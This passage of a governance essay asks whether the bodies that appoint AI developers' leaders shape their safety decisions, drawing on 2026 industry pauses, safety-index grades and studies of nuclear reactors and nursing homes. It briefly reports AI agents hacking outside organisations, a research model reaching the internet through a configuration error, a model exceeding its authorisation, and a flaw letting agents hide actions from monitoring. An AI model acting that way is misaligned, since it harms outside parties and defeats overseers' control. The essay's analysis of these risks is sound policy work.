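The public developer therefore has to be careful but still fast enough to have a real chance of winning, and it must not frighten the others into hurrying. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. Its public universities released a language model called Apertus in 2025, but it was well behind the leading companies' models, so it probably had little effect on their pace.

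The leader of the public developer must also want to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study what happens if a public developer is cautious, but not whether a government would appoint a leader who would make it cautious. The Manhattan Project was also a public developer, and its leaders put speed first because their government did. A president who thought that "whoever wins AI wins" would probably put speed first too. To avoid this, a legislature could make safety the priority in the developer's charter and give its leader a long, protected term, as some countries have done for central banks.

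A government could also help existing developers instead of adding another. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. With few competitors, the extra resources can make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend more of them on safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and the effect on risk reverses. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

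### Bostrom's case for widely owned companies

Bostrom thinks it would be better to leave AGI to private companies, with people and governments around the world owning shares. In his proposal, the host government would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product or shut down development until the companies met safety standards. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

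He argues that this would be fairer than a national project. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

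Bostrom also expects wide ownership to make countries less desperate to win. A Chinese investor with a large stake in an American developer would lose money if China sabotaged it. And because the company and the government would each have considerable power, neither could easily use AGI to seize control of a country.

A government that promises not to nationalise AGI has most reason to break that promise once the technology has become enormously valuable, a problem known as time inconsistency. Bostrom suggests several ways to deter governments from breaking it. Treaties could protect foreign shareholders, and companies could put data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys, and the data centres would shut down without enough of them. Some of these measures would make safety harder, because a powerful model with copies in more countries could be stolen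 from more places.

Bostrom recognises that wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. He suggests, purely as an illustration, ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each for founders and other important parties. If founders held 1% of the company in special shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, which moved the industry closer to his model of ownership, but their founders kept most of the votes. A pension fund in Brazil, for example, can now share in Anthropic's profits but has almost no say in who runs the company.

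If there are several companies, the proposal also leaves competition between them largely unchanged. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or many. He accepts that a leading developer may be unable to pause for safety work when others are close behind, and that this could justify a single company, with the government impeding or merging its rivals. That company's leader would have time to be careful, but nobody else could make up for the leader's mistakes.

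Bostrom argues that the faster AI advances, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the people in charge. If AI advances very quickly, regulators won't be able to write rules fast enough. He compares the people in charge to field commanders, who must use their own judgement. He therefore suggests regular meetings between a developer and senior officials, or government representatives inside the company. Those representatives would learn about a dangerous model before its release, but whether they objected would depend on who had sent them.

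## Whether the appointer changes safety decisions: the evidence

If it matters who appoints the leaders of AI developers, companies with different appointers should respond differently to the same problem. In 2026 they faced such a problem, because the newest models had become good enough at hacking to break into other organisations' computers.

### Pauses, delays and a dropped promise

OpenAI slowed its AI training more than once. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Early tests then suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI hadn't released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for the changes the company announced on 18 August. It had paused some training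 for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). It also moved resources into safety work, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests,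 the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In February, Anthropic loosened its policy by dropping its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. But in August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. In July it had admitted that its models broke into three real organisations during such tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

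Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but initially restricted access to it (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, claiming that it matched recent OpenAI and Anthropic models (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). xAI doesn't appear to have announced a pause of its own.

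| Date in 2026 | Developer | Who chooses the directors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Trust and shareholders | Drops its promise to pause development |
| 12 August | xAI | Elon Musk | Releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Trust and shareholders | Discloses a pause of several weeks in riskier training |
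| 15 September | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg cites the delay of a Muse model |
| 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Stops training its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Announces Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access |

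It is unclear who inside each company made most of these decisions. If OpenAI's managers already wanted to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the Foundation's safety committee made no difference.

### Different appointers, similar decisions

The clearest similarity is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has independent experts grade developers about twice a year. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), these changes suggest that the developers' voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

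A trust has the main say over who sits on one of those four boards, a nonprofit foundation over another, a pair of founders over the third and a single founder over the fourth, yet all four companies moved in the same direction. Some of the new policies let a company consider what its rivals are doing when it decides how strict to be. All four companies had also banned military uses of their models, and they reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This pattern is what one would expect if competition matters more than the choice of leader.

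Anthropic's change of policy is particularly hard to explain solely by who appoints its leaders. The founders were in charge, and the Trust existed, both before and after the company dropped its promise, so something else must have changed. The company's chief scientist pointed to competition.

Some companies then paused even after dropping their promises to pause, so the promises were evidently a poor guide to what the companies would do after an accident. But the pauses were short, and no leading developer has tried pausing for a year. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to less than four weeks, and Anthropic's lasted "several" weeks.

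Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three said clearly what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

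### How outside experts grade the developers

For the 2026 edition of the index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as governance and testing for dangerous abilities. Staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

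The table compares the results with those of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July of that year.

| Developer | Score in summer 2025 | Score in summer 2026 | Overall grade in 2026 | Governance grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
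| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The two developers whose appointers have a public mission scored highest, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But OpenAI's score is closer to that of Google DeepMind, which no foundation or trust oversees, than to Anthropic's. No developer scored above a D+ on preparing for AI that escapes human control.

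Meta and xAI each have a single controlling founder, but over the year Meta's score rose by about a quarter while xAI's almost halved. Musk controlled xAI throughout, so a change of appointer can't explain its fall. Founder control alone can't explain the gap between the two companies either, though who the founder is might. In 2026 xAI failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey, which may also account for part of its fall.

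Companies that publish little tend to get low grades, and the experts can't always tell whether a company is careless or just secretive. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and one indicator is whether they answered it. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. The evidence stops on 3 June, so the index covers Anthropic's dropped promise but none of the pauses in the second half of the year.

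A more important limit for judging appointers is that one of the 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A company can therefore earn a better grade for having a trust or a foundation, even if the trust or foundation changes nothing. Leaving out the governance area gives a rough estimate of the effect. When the published letter grades are converted to numbers, Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 0.60 across all six areas and by 0.46 across the other five. So governance accounts for about a quarter of the lead, but the order of the top companies is the same without it.

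### Too few companies, too much in common

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be the only two of the nine where a body with a public mission can choose most or all of the directors. If the ranking were random, those two would take the top two places, as they did, only once in 36 times. Luck is not a very good explanation, but the test favors this conclusion because it is easy to pick a grouping that fits once the results are known.

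The founders' own caution may explain the safety work better than the appointers' influence does, since it could have led to both the unusual structures and the safety work. Founders who chose an unusual structure would also want to show that it worked. Separating their influence from that of the appointers would require many developers whose appointer changed for reasons unrelated to safety.

Events that affect several developers at once make the comparison harder still. OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" at the American government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. That could be mistaken for a cautious leader's decision. The government also ordered the temporary limits on Anthropic's most advanced models and lifted them on 30 June, NDTV reports. We can learn little from either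 case about the people who chose the companies' leaders.

Public pressure has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it hopes its grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies to do better. If they do, a developer owned by impatient investors may copy the safety policies of one overseen by trustees, and the two will look alike even though the trustees caused the improvement at both. Developers can also copy weaker policies. One of the institute's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety policies across the industry.

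Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI chose when to announce its pauses and how to describe them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI from the inside in a 2026 pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes. A developer that never invites such a review may look safer than one that does.

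### Nuclear plants under new owners

Industries with many similar sites offer a better test if only some of the sites change owners. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

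Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found the opposite. She compared the change in each reactor's record after its sale with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities had kept. This controls for lasting differences between reactors, such as their design, and for trends that affected every reactor. The estimates below come from an earlier version of the study, which covers 103 reactors and appears in her thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013).

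| Type of event | Average per reactor per year | Change after sale | Plausible range (95% confidence) | Change after sale at a given level of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned changes in power | 0.86 | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement action by the regulator | 0.44 | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

All three ranges in the fourth column include zero, so the unadjusted comparison can't rule out that the sales had no effect, though it makes a large increase in unplanned power changes or enforcement action unlikely. The last column adjusts for reactors running more of the time under their new owners, which gave them more opportunity to have an accident. After this adjustment, the falls in power changes and enforcement action are statistically significant, but the fall in fires is still uncertain.

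Hausman's explanation is that accidents became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once it is built. An American government report put the running cost at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against about 4.1 cents for plants that burn coal, oil or gas. If electricity sells for what those plants cost to run, an average reactor loses roughly $370,000 each day it is shut. A regulated utility could often pass that loss on to its customers, but an independent company had to bear it.

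Some of the improvement might have been a recovery that would have happened without the sales. In the late 1990s, the reactors that utilities later sold had been producing less electricity, largely because a few had been shut for long periods. Enforcement action at those reactors had also been rising before the sales. However, the two groups had no statistically significant differences in safety before the sales, and the improvements continued in later years.

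Because the new owners might have hidden more problems, Hausman chose measures that are hard to falsify, such as sudden changes in power, which show up in the electricity a plant delivers. She also found that the regulator penalised the sold plants less often for withholding information or punishing staff who raised safety concerns, though such cases are rare.

Two limits are more serious for applying the result to AI. Owners and price rules changed at almost the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of a new owner from the effect of letting any owner keep the profit. The study also measures small failures rather than meltdowns. Small failures probably go with a higher risk of a meltdown, but nobody can observe that risk directly.

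Hausman (2014) warned in a summary of the research that the result depends on a strict regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep inspectors permanently at a plant and close it if the commission considers it unsafe, so an owner whose plant endangers its neighbours also risks losing sales. She also warned that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs because it would have few future profits to protect. An AI developer running out of money could have a similar incentive to neglect safety.

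### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and look for a high return within a few years. They owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that patients were more likely to die if a private equity firm had bought their nursing home. The study covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. It follows 4.2 million patients on short stays, usually after a hospital procedure, paid for by Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. The main measure is death during the stay or in the 90 days after it, partly because death is hard to dispute.

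A simple before-and-after comparison shows an increase in deaths of about 2%. But the homes took healthier patients after the purchase, which would have hidden some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on patients' tendency to choose a home nearby. Whether private equity owns the nearest home has little to do with how ill a patient is, so distance can separate the home's effect from differences in the patients who choose it. This method gives an increase of 11%. If 150 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, a 2% increase means three more deaths and an 11% increase means about 16 more.

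An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated the increase at 10% and the total at 20,150 lives over twelve years.

The homes also changed in ways that could explain the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and government quality ratings fell. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is the most medical, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants. Interest payments more than tripled, and the quality measures fell most at homes with more debt.

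As with the reactors, nobody assigned the owners at random. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that death rates were already rising before the purchases. The result also held among only the large chains that had stayed the same size, so it isn't just an effect of small homes joining big companies. But the homes that private equity firms chose not to buy might have fared differently. Some patients also seem to have benefited slightly.

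Other researchers have reached different conclusions. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, although it didn't examine deaths. Another found that staffing improved after private equity purchases where homes faced more competition and worsened where they faced less. Two studies of the Covid-19 pandemic found that homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better. The 11% increase is therefore strong evidence about a large group of patients in one period, but it doesn't establish how investors affect homes in general.

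The study compares one kind of investor with others, not investors with charities or trustees, because all the nursing homes in it were run for profit. It suggests that a change from one kind of investor to another can affect whether residents survive. This is relevant to AI developers because most of them will have profit-seeking investors, whoever elects their directors.

### When a profitable accident record is also a safe one

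Owners' stronger interest in profit was associated with better safety at reactors but more deaths in nursing homes. These results are consistent once we account for how much the owner loses from a failure.

Suppose an owner can spend $1 million a year to cut the chance of a failure from 15% to 5%. A failure costs the owner L, but only if somebody notices and can make the owner pay, which happens with probability d. The spending is profitable if:

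d × 10% × L > $1 million

If L is $20 million and everyone notices, the left side is $2 million, and an owner who cares only about profit will spend the money. If there is only a one in five chance that anyone notices, the left side falls to $0.4 million, and the same owner won't spend it. A more relaxed owner might spend half a million dollars in both cases, out of habit or duty. Replacing that owner with one who cares only about profit would then improve safety in the first case and worsen it in the second.

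Reactors are close to the first case, since the owner loses money from the first hour of a shutdown. Nursing homes are closer to the second, because the government provides about three-quarters of their revenue, patients often go to the nearest home whatever its rating, and many can't judge the care they get or complain about it. Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the study, called the incentives "misaligned" in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*.

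| | Nuclear reactors | Nursing homes | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an ordinary failure costs the owner | Lost sales during a shutdown | Often little | A lot if it becomes public, otherwise little |
| Who can see poor safety | Inspectors, some of them permanently on site | Patients and families, with difficulty | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Who pays for a catastrophe | The industry up to a limit, then the government | The patients | The developer until its money runs out, then the victims |

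Nuclear companies have another reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. In 2010, each reactor's owner had to buy $375 million of insurance, and after a serious accident anywhere in the country, owners would have to contribute about $112 million for every reactor they ran. The insurance and the contributions for all 104 reactors came to roughly $12 billion, and the government would pay for any damage beyond that. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies realised that one unsafe plant could get every plant closed, so they set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing a disaster at a rival, but they don't have to pay into a common fund if one happens.

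AI developers' safety decisions vary in how visible they are to outsiders. If a model breaks into another company's computers and the news gets out, customers and governments react quickly, and even leaders chosen by impatient investors have reason to stop and fix the problem. That may be why the pauses of 2026 looked so similar. Decisions about how staff use a new model are much harder for outsiders to see. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers finished examining OpenAI's models only after a period of broad internal use, and no other company disclosed how such tests relate to its internal use.

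If this reasoning is right, who appoints a developer's leaders should matter least for failures that become public and most for risks that only the developer's own staff can see. The 2026 comparison consists almost entirely of decisions that companies announced or journalists uncovered, so it probably understates how much the appointer matters.
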